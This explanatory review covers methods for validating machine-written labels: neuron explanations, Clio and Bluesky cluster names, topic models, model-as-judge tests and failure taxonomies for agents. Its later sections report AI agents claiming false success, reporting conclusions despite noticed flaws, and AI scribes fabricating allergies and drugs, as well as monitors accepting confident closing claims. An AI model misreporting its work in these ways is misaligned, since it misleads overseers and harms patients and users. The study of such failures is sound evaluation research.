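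The other saving comes from handling mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of 50,000 images, one worker with that error rate would correctly mark 385 images and wrongly mark about 11,400. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to turn several answers into a probability that the concept is present:

P(present | answers) = P(answers | present) × P(present) / P(answers)

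With a prior probability of 5% and three workers, the probability that the concept is present rises to 66% if all three say yes. If two say yes and one says no, it is only 15%, although a majority vote would record the concept as present. The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that the sampling method reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduces the number of answers per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the evaluation's cost by a factor of about 40. The team tested the combination on ten neurons, using nine workers per image and treating the dataset's own labels as the correct answers. They then evaluated 1,000 labels, using 180 images and three workers for each, for $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

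The labels came from five methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The table gives each method's correlation, averaged over the two classifiers.

| Method | How it finds a label | Prior from SigLIP | Same prior for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts with an image-text model | 0.146 | 0.098 |
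| INVERT | Picks the dataset class that best separates high from low activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | Lets a language-model agent run experiments on the neuron | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the strongest examples | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first with both priors. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.067 with the SigLIP prior, which may favour it because it used SigLIP to find its labels. With the same prior for every image, the lead falls to 0.016 and is not statistically significant in either classifier.

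All the correlations are low. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did poorly partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce labels that are too specific. According to an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), these methods may do better on SAE features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. That version also warns that crowd workers may favour simple labels over those that need specialist knowledge.

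The workers agreed only weakly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for one classifier and 0.19 for the other. On the ten test neurons, kappa was 0.40 for the workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers. Better judges would therefore improve the data, but some of the disagreement came from labels nobody could apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

### Rating the names of Bluesky clusters

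Singh and colleagues used a simpler design to check names for clusters of moderated Bluesky posts. The language model Qwen3-VL-32B had summarised a sample of posts from each cluster and turned the summaries into names such as "Anti-MAGA mockery". Three annotators then rated the names of 31 randomly selected clusters from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). They saw each name alongside the model's summary and up to ten posts from the cluster.

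The mean rating was 4.58, and 92.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5. No annotator gave any name a 1 or a 2. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.686, and 95.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by at most one point.

These are good results for the question the annotators answered, but the design probably biased them towards accepting the names. They saw the name and summary alongside the posts, so they could interpret an ambiguous post as the model had. The model also derived the name from the summary, so a mistake in the summary would make a wrong name look better supported. Singh and colleagues did not compare this with a design that hid the summary, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown. A high alpha doesn't rule out anchoring, because all three annotators saw the same summary.

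The annotators also saw only posts from the cluster whose name they were rating. They could mark a name as too broad if they rated it 3 or lower, but the ratings did not test whether the name distinguished the cluster from its neighbours, as the labelling prompt had required. For sensitive categories, the researchers withheld images and videos to protect the annotators, who therefore had less evidence than the model for names that depended on pictures.

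The sample is also small. The annotators called none of the 31 names inappropriate, but the true share they would call inappropriate could still be about 9%. The mean of 4.58 is hard to interpret without knowing how they would have rated a wrong name. Giving some clusters the name of a neighbouring cluster would provide that comparison, and mixing in posts from neighbouring clusters would show whether a name distinguishes its own cluster from those around it.

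### When a model can replace a human judge

Researchers often check a model against a few human judgements before leaving the rest to it, but close agreement on single items may not be enough to justify this. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators used labels to predict activations, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. Yet the feature scores based on the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with those based on the humans'. With about 15 predictions per feature, one different answer can change a feature's score by 7 percentage points, enough to reorder features with similar scores.

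Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual people. The test leaves out one human judge at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the rest. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the judges. The test needs at least three human judges and 50 to 100 items.

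It also needs the same people to judge every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws items and three human answers for each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and measures how alpha changes. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth:

allowed loss in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

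If the human alpha is 0.686, as in the Bluesky study, the allowed loss is about 0.03. The model passes only if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the loss is smaller than this.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 47%, but it gave models several chances to pass. Every model passed on one dataset, but none passed with the default prompt on four others, including one about loneliness where the human alpha was 0.90. A model that passes on one kind of label may therefore fail on another.

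One dataset had known answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model answering at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

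### Why two models agreeing is weaker evidence

A second judge is most useful when the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and when they agree, their answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on 4.5% of questions, and when they agree, their answer is wrong about 5% of the time.

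A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.391 among nine models. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence as *k* correlated ones is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models, this gives 2.18. Two models with the same correlation are worth 1.44 independent judges, and no number of additional ones would raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set of about 1,000.

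Using a more varied panel of models has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. More accurate models don't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

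People can make correlated errors too, especially if they share training or have read the same model-written summary. Two people count as independent only if they work separately and nothing in the study leads them towards the same answer. Human judges have a further advantage for machine-written labels because the labeller is a language model, and a model acting as judge may misread a category in the same way and approve the mistake.

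## Testing the names of clusters and topics

A cluster's name can be wrong even if the labelling step worked well. In a pipeline such as Anthropic's Clio, a mistake in summarising or grouping the conversations can also produce a misleading name.

Researchers can check whether a cluster's members fit its name, whether items outside the cluster also fit it, whether rerunning the pipeline gives the same result, and whether the pipeline recovers predefined categories. A name can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

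### How a misleading name arises

Tamkin and colleagues used a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to summarise each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. They embedded the summaries and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres among the items and assigns each item to the nearest one. For each cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that were closest to its centre. It wrote a name of at most ten words, meant to fit the members but not their neighbours. Claude also grouped the clusters under broader headings, which it named. The estimated cost for 100,000 conversations was about $49.

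The table gives an invented example of a fault in each step.

| Faulty step | Example | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A user asks for help with a CV and then with a scam email, but the summary mentions only the email | Compare the summary with the full conversation |
| Grouping | Conversations about share prices and about business case studies have accurate summaries but end up in one cluster | Have several people name the cluster from its members, without seeing the machine's name, and see whether they disagree |
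| Name | Every member asks for gambling spam, but the name is "write marketing text" | People who name the cluster independently agree with each other but not with the machine |

It makes sense to check the summaries first, then the grouping, then the name. Reviewers who judge members only by their summaries will accept a cluster in which all the summaries contain the same mistake. If the grouping is bad, rewriting the name will not help much, because there may be no short, specific name that fits all the members.

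Text that has nothing to do with the topic can cause bad groupings. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) clusters records of AI agents at work to find tasks that the agents repeat. In one dataset, the assistant's messages were scripted boilerplate that made different tasks look alike, so El Yadouni and Li embedded only the user's request and the tools the agent used. They also preferred too many clusters to too few, because a task split into two clusters still gives two usable workflows, while a cluster that mixes tasks contaminates the result. However, such splits are also a problem for an analyst who wants to count a behaviour.

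### Do the members fit the name?

Tamkin and colleagues reviewed each stage of Clio by hand, using random conversations and conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The table shows the share of summaries, names and headings that the reviewers judged accurate.

| Stage | Size of the review | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
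| Summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster names | 183 clusters, with 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Broader headings | 183 headings, with 1,094 assignments of clusters to headings | 95% | 99% |

Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. If any request was harmful, the model usually included it. This helps with finding misuse, but it biases a count of what people use Claude for, because a conversation with one harmful request among many ordinary ones is likely to end up in a cluster about the harmful one.

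The reviewers also looked for conversations in the wrong cluster, and judged about 3% of a typical cluster's members to be doubtful. The names therefore have an average recall of about 97%. Many of the mistakes were subtle. For example, a cluster named "analyze business case studies" might include a request to analyse a stock that was not part of any case study.

Clio's cluster names were accurate for 99% of 100 random clusters and 96% of 83 flagged ones, which is about one wrong name and three wrong names. Chance could easily produce such a small difference, so it doesn't show that Clio names harmful clusters less accurately. The broader headings were more accurate for the flagged data.

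The most common fault in the names of flagged clusters was describing the type of harm too generically. This finding also rests on about three names, but it is plausible. The labelling prompt warns against such names, giving "Write erotic content" as an example of one that is too general. A model that avoids harmful subjects may still choose a vague phrase, and summaries without names or identifying details give it fewer specifics to use. A generic name can be true of every member of a cluster, but a safety team that reads "produce harmful content" can't tell whether to look for scams or weapons.

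The reviewers saw each name while judging it, as in the Bluesky study, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. The review also describes models from 2024, so its percentages may not hold for a pipeline built on current models.

Names can fit much less well when the members are descriptions of errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes. Models searched 565 notes for errors, and a panel of other model calls tried to refute each candidate. The researchers embedded descriptions of the 618 errors that survived, clustered them by density, and had a model name the 17 resulting clusters, which contained 563 of the errors.

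The largest cluster has 111 members and is named "Allergy status and medication list omissions", but 20 of the members came from a search for fabrications, which are the opposite of omissions. In one case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. In another, it replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. All the members concern allergies or medication, so the grouping may be reasonable and only the word "omissions" may be wrong. Fox and colleagues point out the mismatch.

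Their clusters also show that a fitting name doesn't establish a general pattern. "Family-history relative and lineage misassignment" has 18 members, all from one product's note on a single consultation. The same error could also be counted more than once if several searches found it. The researchers estimate that the 111 members of the largest cluster represent only about 47 distinct errors. A reader therefore needs to know the number of separate sources behind a cluster as well as its size.

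### Do other items fit the name too?

Reviewing a cluster's members does not show how many items outside the cluster also fit its name. Suppose a cluster named "debug Python code" has 1,000 conversations, of which 970 fit the name. Another 1,000 conversations about debugging Python are in a cluster named "fix data analysis scripts". The name "debug Python code" has a recall of 97%, but its precision is only 970/1,970, or 49%. An analyst who reported that 1,000 users wanted help debugging Python would miss about half of them.

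This can happen in Clio. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, and their manual review covered only the members of each cluster. The broader headings reduce the problem if Claude places both clusters under the same one. Clio also discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, to protect users' privacy, so some conversations that fit a name may not appear in the results at all. (Anthropic does not apply this limit when it uses Clio for safety enforcement.)

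Mixing in conversations from neighbouring clusters would show whether a name is too broad, as it would for the Bluesky names, provided the judges don't know which cluster each conversation came from. If they decide that the name fits 29 of 30 members and 12 of 30 neighbours, it describes the members well but doesn't distinguish them from the neighbours. Clio's labeller sees conversations from neighbouring clusters when it writes a name, which should help, but checking whether it did requires a test on neighbours the labeller hasn't seen.

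As with other tests that use hard negatives, the result does not show how common a behaviour is. To estimate that, judges need a random sample of all conversations, including those that Clio left out.

### Having people work out the topic

Researchers have tested topics this way since before language models could name them. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur together and scores how strongly each document belongs to each topic. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion test, in which people see some of a topic's most probable words mixed with one word from another topic and try to pick out the intruder. In "season, game, league, runs, insurance", most people would choose "insurance". If people do no better than guessing, the topic's words have no recognisable theme.

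Word intrusion tests only the words. A topic can have a clear list of baseball terms and still contain documents about other sports. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, therefore designed a test around documents:

1. A person reads seven documents from the topic and its 15 most probable words, then writes a name for it.
2. The person rates seven more documents from 1 to 5 by how well they fit that name. These documents cover the range of the topic model's scores, and one has a score near zero.
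3. The person ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

Raters never see a machine-written name, so it cannot influence their ratings. The test compares each rater's ratings with the other raters' and with the topic model's scores.

The researchers tested three topic models on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills, recruiting at least four people per topic. MALLET uses a statistical method from 2003, CTM uses a neural network, and BERTopic clusters embeddings. As a reference, the researchers also took six clusters directly from Wikipedia's categories. The table shows agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and averaged over eight topics per model and dataset.

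| Source of the topics | Wikipedia: rating | Wikipedia: ranking | Bills: rating | Bills: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MALLET | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The high agreement on Wikipedia's own categories shows that people can do the task when the category is clear. Low agreement on a topic therefore suggests a problem with the topic. Hoyle and colleagues found that such topics were usually too broad or combined several themes. For example, one BERTopic topic had the top words "yard", "season", "team", "yards" and "league", and its names included "Sports champions" and "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players".

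The inference is less secure for the bills, because they had no reference set. People without a background in law may disagree about a good legislative topic. Agreement also varied a lot between topics, and Hoyle and colleagues caution against using alpha to rank the three models.

If people agree with each other but not with the topic model, the category is clear and the model has assigned documents to it badly. BERTopic sometimes left out relevant documents, which Hoyle and colleagues attribute to its rigid way of assigning them. MALLET sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit better. Neither fault would show in a list of the topic's words.

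The same design could test a machine-written name. Half of the judges would write their own name for the cluster, and the other half would receive the machine's. Both groups would then rate the same documents. If the judges given the machine's name agreed less well with the cluster, the problem would probably be the name rather than the grouping.

Hoyle and colleagues also had language models perform the task and used the alternative annotator test to compare them with people. The probability that GPT-4o mini was at least as good as a randomly chosen person was 0.56 on ratings of Wikipedia articles and 0.65 on ratings of bills. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities were 0.22 and 0.30.

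Ranking topics by quality was harder. The researchers scored each topic by how well ratings of its documents matched the topic model, then compared the language models' rankings with people's. On Wikipedia, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.48 for the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and 0.22 for GPT-4o mini. One person compared with the average of the others reached 0.41. The usual automatic measure, which scores a topic by how often its top words occur together, had a correlation of −0.15. A model therefore predicts people's rankings much better than word counts do, but any single judge, human or model, gives only a rough ranking.

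A single model cannot replace a group of people, because disagreement within the group reveals a bad topic. Hoyle and colleagues ran the same model five times and averaged its answers, which does not measure that disagreement.

### Does a rerun give the same clusters?

Several steps in a clustering pipeline involve chance. Clio's labeller, for example, reads a random sample of a cluster's members and runs at a temperature of 1, which makes its wording vary. On a second run, it could give the same cluster a different name. This is harmless if both names pick out the same conversations, as "debug Python code" and "fix Python errors" would. To check, researchers can have a judge apply each name to the same items, then compare the answers.

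Changes in the grouping matter more. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures them by looking at pairs of items. If A pairs share a cluster in one run, B pairs share one in the other run, T pairs share one in both, and there are N pairs altogether, then

ARI = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

AB/N is the number of pairs expected to share a cluster in both runs by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

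Suppose one run divides six items into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 possible pairs, six share a cluster in the first run, seven in the second and four in both. The ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Both runs group or separate 10 of the pairs in the same way, a raw agreement of 67%, but much of that would occur by chance.

Fox and colleagues repeated their clustering of scribe errors with three random seeds and got 17, 20 and 21 clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, so most of the boundaries stayed in place. Changing the settings that control how fine the clusters are had a larger effect, producing between 17 and 54 clusters. These results are better evidence that several groups of errors recur than that there are exactly 17 types.

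A pipeline's stability also depends on its data. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, used a method similar to Clio's to label what users wanted from AI assistants. The method starts with more k-means clusters than necessary, has a language model describe each one from ten members and ten non-members, and then asks the model which clusters to merge. In repeated runs, the clusters were highly stable on three of five datasets.

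The exceptions were programming questions and insurance underwriting, which can both be divided sensibly in more than one way. A programming question could be grouped by language or by type of problem, and an insurance case by the underwriting task or by the client's business. If the clusters change between runs for this reason, each name may be accurate but reflect only one of several natural ways to divide the data. Asking for a specific division in the summary prompt, such as by programming language, might make the clusters more stable.

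Soroka and colleagues compared this with a simpler method in which GPT-4.1 read conversations one at a time and gave each an existing label or a new one. The clusters depended on the order of the conversations. On a dataset about online shopping, the model put every conversation in one cluster, "Online Shopping and Purchase". A pipeline that did this every time would be perfectly stable and its label would fit every conversation, but the label wouldn't show what the shoppers wanted.

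Changing the clustering method is a harder test than changing the random seed. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied two methods to 14,648 papers about the limitations of language models. One, based on the HDBSCAN algorithm, assigned each paper to at most one topic. The other, LLooM, had a language model write topics and then decide which applied to each paper, so a paper could have several.

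Both methods found large topics such as reasoning, hallucination and security, but they grouped the papers quite differently. The adjusted mutual information between the two groupings was 0.23 for conference papers and 0.22 for preprints. This measure is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match only by chance. Using one randomly chosen LLooM topic for each paper probably lowered the scores somewhat.

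Two experts then assigned a sample of 110 papers to the topics from each method. For conference papers, they agreed with HDBSCAN's assignments almost as well as with each other's (kappa of 0.74 and 0.79). On LLooM's topics, a chance-corrected agreement score for multiple labels was 0.61 between the experts and the method and 0.70 between the experts. Agreement was lower for preprints. So people can find two sets of clusters reasonable even when the sets divide the papers very differently. The sample left out LLooM's largest preprint topic, "Trustworthiness", because it overlapped so much with others, although this kind of check should catch topics that broad.

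The choice of method affected conclusions about trends. Among preprints, the share of work on bias fell significantly in the LLooM results but showed no trend in the HDBSCAN results. The share on long contexts fell significantly only in the HDBSCAN results. Kostikova and colleagues therefore rely mainly on results that both methods support, which is sensible for any claim about how common a topic is.

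### Does the pipeline recover known categories?

Nobody knows the correct clusters for real conversations. A known-answer test avoids this problem by running the pipeline on data with categories that researchers chose in advance. It also tests all the steps together, which can reveal mistakes that reviewing each step separately would miss.

Tamkin and colleagues began with 20 ordinary categories, such as "financial planning and investment", and 18 concerning ones, such as questions about making illegal drugs. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests divided each category into narrower topics. Claude then wrote user messages on those topics, varying their length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as the assistant. This produced 19,476 ordinary and 19,488 concerning conversations in 15 languages.

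Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of correct categories and had it assign each cluster to the one that fit best. It placed 94% of ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy was 84% for concerning conversations.

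Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of ten percentage points with so many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues suggest three reasons for it:

- Claude may be evasive about harmful subjects when it summarises or names them, which would be a real weakness in Clio.
- Claude may also have been evasive when it wrote the test conversations, so some of them may be poor examples of their category.
- Some categories overlap. A conversation about a miracle cure that doctors supposedly suppress could belong under both "fringe conspiracy theories" and "pseudoscientific health practices", but the test accepts only one answer.

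The researchers do not say how much each reason contributed, so 84% is not a reliable estimate of Clio's accuracy on harmful material. People could separate the causes by reading a sample of the misplaced conversations. They would attribute a mistake to the test data if the conversation doesn't match its intended category, to an overly strict answer key if it matches two categories, and to Clio otherwise.

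Even the 94% is weak evidence of how well Clio would name clusters on its own, because giving it the correct categories makes the test easier. Clio does not have to discover the category "financial planning and investment", decide how broad it should be, or name it. The test also ignores mistakes within a category. Suppose a cluster contains 60 questions about share prices and 40 about pensions, and its name mentions only pensions. If Clio assigns the cluster to financial planning, all 100 conversations count as correct.

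The number of clusters also affects what the test measures. If each cluster contained only one conversation, the test would measure how well Claude sorts single conversations into 20 given categories, without testing the clustering. Anthropic does not publish its exact settings for *k*, the number of clusters, because they could help people keep coordinated misuse too small for Clio to detect as a separate cluster.

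Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the same data without giving it the categories, but they judged these results by eye instead of scoring them. Most clusters were sensible. The largest cluster of requests for help with academic cheating was named "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But Clio placed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which is technically correct but nearly useless to someone looking for political conversations.

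*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) scored several methods that had to find their own topics. One dataset contained congressional bills with existing topic labels. The scores were the ARI, purity and normalised mutual information (NMI). Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common known category in their cluster. NMI measures how much a document's cluster reveals about its known category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

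| Method | Topics found in the bills | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, the statistical method that MALLET uses | 65 (set in advance) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| TopicGPT, which prompts a GPT model for topics | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| The TopicGPT method with the small model Mistral 7B | 317 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| LLooM | 44 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| BASS, in which people approve or revise a model's suggestions | 46 on average | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

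Mistral has the highest purity and the lowest ARI and NMI. It produced 317 topics, and small clusters tend to be pure whether or not they are useful. Putting every document in its own cluster would give a perfect purity of 1. Li and colleagues therefore report all three scores.

The other dataset consisted of 2,000 science-fiction plots that a model had written around 16 themes. TopicGPT found only four topics, and LLooM found 269. Their NMI scores were 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.56 for LDA. These results show how much harder the task can be when a pipeline has to choose its own categories, although they are not directly comparable with Clio's 94% because the methods and data differ.

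BASS, the researchers' own method, reached an NMI of 0.69 on the plots. Users read documents one at a time and either accepted one of three suggested topics or wrote their own. A classifier then applied their topics to the remaining documents. Users had to label only about 50 documents each, so a little human help with naming can prevent many of the generic topics a model would produce alone.

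## Testing taxonomies of model failures

A failure taxonomy can be poor even if each category has an accurate name. It may leave out some failures, or contain categories that nobody can tell apart. Independent judges may sort the same failures differently. The categories may also appear as often in successful runs as in failed ones, in which case they explain little about why runs fail.

Researchers need to check for these problems together, because fixing one can easily make another worse. A taxonomy with the single category "the agent made a mistake" covers every failure, and judges will always agree on how to apply it, but it doesn't distinguish one type of failure from another.

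*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used taxonomy of agent failures with 14 modes, such as step repetition and incorrect verification. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the modes come from more than 200 records of runs in seven agent frameworks. Problems with specifications make up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and verification 21%.

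### Describing failures before seeing the categories

Pitre and colleagues tested the coverage of their taxonomy of failed debates, which has 26 failure types under six headings. Three annotators read each of 200 randomly chosen failed runs and described what went wrong, without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then matched the descriptions to categories. Of the errors the annotators identified, 93.4% fit a specific category and 98.1% fit one of the six headings.

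This order avoids anchoring the annotators on the taxonomy. But the matching depended on the researchers' judgement, and the 200 runs apparently came from the same collection they had used to build the taxonomy.

They also measured how many runs it takes to find every category. A random sample of 50 runs contained all six headings but only 81% of the 26 types on average, and 500 runs contained 95%. The rarest type, sycophancy, appeared in one of the 3,211 failed runs. A small sample can therefore miss the rare failures that a safety team is looking for. This test can't reveal categories missing from the taxonomy, because it only counts those already in it.

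### Coverage of later failures

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, built a taxonomy of 65 failure types from 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 found on GitHub. To test it, they finalized the categories, then collected 69 failures from newer papers. They could place all of them except a case of "context collapse".

The 65 types include general ones for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism. One of these accounts for 6.4% of the GitHub failures, so a taxonomy can cover a failure without identifying its mechanism.

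Deciding whether a taxonomy covers a failure also takes judgement. Li and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many of 50 GitHub failures MAST could not express. Matching the two taxonomies type by type gave 33, and inspecting the failures one at a time gave 39. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures (a kappa of about 0.32). Most of the failures fall outside MAST by either method, which isn't surprising because many involve outside tools and services, while MAST was designed for cooperating agents and describes their coordination in more detail.

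### Overlapping categories

Good coverage is less useful if several categories fit the same failure. In the taxonomy of failed debates, "corrective signal ignored" means that the agents did not take up a useful correction, and "ignored or weakly adopted correction" means that they did not take one up strongly enough. Two careful annotators could easily put the same failure in different categories.

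Two categories can often occur together without overlapping in meaning, simply because both are common. Recovery failures appear in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%, so they would occur together in about 79% of these debates even if they were independent. They actually occur together in 78.6%. A more informative test of overlap is to give judges passages that fit one of two similar categories and count how often they confuse the two.

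### Agreement between people and models

Pitre and colleagues' annotators first described the failures in their own words, then saw the taxonomy and marked every category that applied. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of categories that both annotators in a pair chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Agreement was 0.82 for the six headings and 0.73 for the specific categories.

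The Jaccard index, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance agreement, which is high here because two of the headings apply to most failed runs. If two people each assigned headings at random, at the rates found in the failed runs, their Jaccard index would average about 0.5. The 0.82 is good, but it should be compared with 0.5 rather than with zero.

The automatic pipeline reached an F1 of 0.91 on headings and 0.84 on specific categories, measured against human labels after the annotators had resolved their disagreements. These scores pool all the decisions, so a category that appears in only a few runs hardly affects them.

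Other studies report kappa. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 45 failure patterns in 800 attempts by AI agents to carry out research projects. Three experts applied the patterns to 50 of the attempts and revised the taxonomy over five rounds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies a single category, false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. For example, a customer-service agent announces a refund when the database contains none.

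| Judgement | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: failure type, GitHub | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues: failure type, research papers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fei and colleagues: failure pattern | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Advani: false success or honest failure | Not measured | 0.71 |

On the GitHub failures, the main annotator agreed more closely with a model, DeepSeek-V3.1, than with a second person. This doesn't show that the model is the better judge, because the researchers had used a language model to propose candidate labels, which may have pulled the main annotator towards the model's answers. The second person saw neither the earlier labels nor any model output. The two comparisons also used different samples, since the model labelled every failure and the second person labelled only 150 from GitHub and 80 from papers.

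The experts' kappa of 0.85 is probably somewhat optimistic, because they measured it on the sample they had used to refine the taxonomy. The model's 0.75 comes from an agent that could open the code, logs and data files from each attempt. A model that made a single pass over the transcript reached only 0.53, although it got 84.6% of the individual decisions right. Many failures, such as a report that describes a method the code never used, do not show in the transcript.

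The kappa of 0.71 for false success measures agreement between human labels and GPT-5's on 200 runs that had all failed, so the judges only had to decide whether the agent had claimed success. In practice, a monitor isn't told whether the task failed. Advani tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on distinguishing false successes from real ones, and they did poorly. The best AUROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, and supplying the full task specification did not improve on it. All five tended to accept confident closing messages as true. Newer models may do better.

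### Categories that are hard to judge

In a pilot, Li and colleagues got a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of cases on the boundary between categories. For example, a failed call to an outside tool may look the same whether the agent invented an argument or the tool was offline. They added rules for such cases, which count an invented argument as the agent's failure but not an offline tool, and count a garbled reply that the agent failed to check as a mixed failure. In the later check between two people, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. It was lowest for deciding the stage of the work at which a failure from a research paper began.

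Fei and colleagues have less confidence in patterns that concern an agent's depth of thought or ability to change course. A failure to consider a second hypothesis leaves no evidence in the files, unlike a contradiction between a report and its code. This group also includes the most common pattern in the study, found in 82.5% of the attempts, in which an agent notices a serious flaw and reports its conclusion anyway. That pattern should be easier to verify than the rest of the group because the agent writes the flaw down.

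False success was hardest to judge when a closing message mixed claims of success with hedging. Advani used text-matching rules to sort the messages, and human labels disagreed with the rules on 17 of the 200 runs. Eleven of those 17 were marked ambiguous in the human check. The sample left out another 361 failed runs that the rules could not classify, so agreement across all failures would probably be lower.

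### Agreement between models as an acceptance test

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents AdaMAST, a method from July 2026 that builds a new taxonomy for each agent system and has models decide whether to accept it. Four models annotate five runs that were not used to build the taxonomy:

1. Each model looks for errors on its own.
2. The models compare their findings and keep the errors that at least two of them support.
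3. They sort each error by whether it concerns the system, an agent's role or the subject matter.
4. They assign specific categories and discuss disagreements for up to two rounds.

The taxonomy passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 for broad areas of failure and coverage is at least 70%. If it fails, the method merges, adds or redefines categories and tries again with five more runs, for up to five rounds. The models also share a growing list of decision rules, examples and pairs of categories they tend to confuse.

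The resulting kappa measures whether models can learn to apply the categories in the same way, not whether they agree independently, because the models have discussed the cases. An error that only one model noticed is dropped by the second step, even if that model was right. Repeated attempts on five runs each also make it easier for a taxonomy to pass by luck. A taxonomy with a 30% chance of passing any one round by luck would pass within five rounds 83% of the time.

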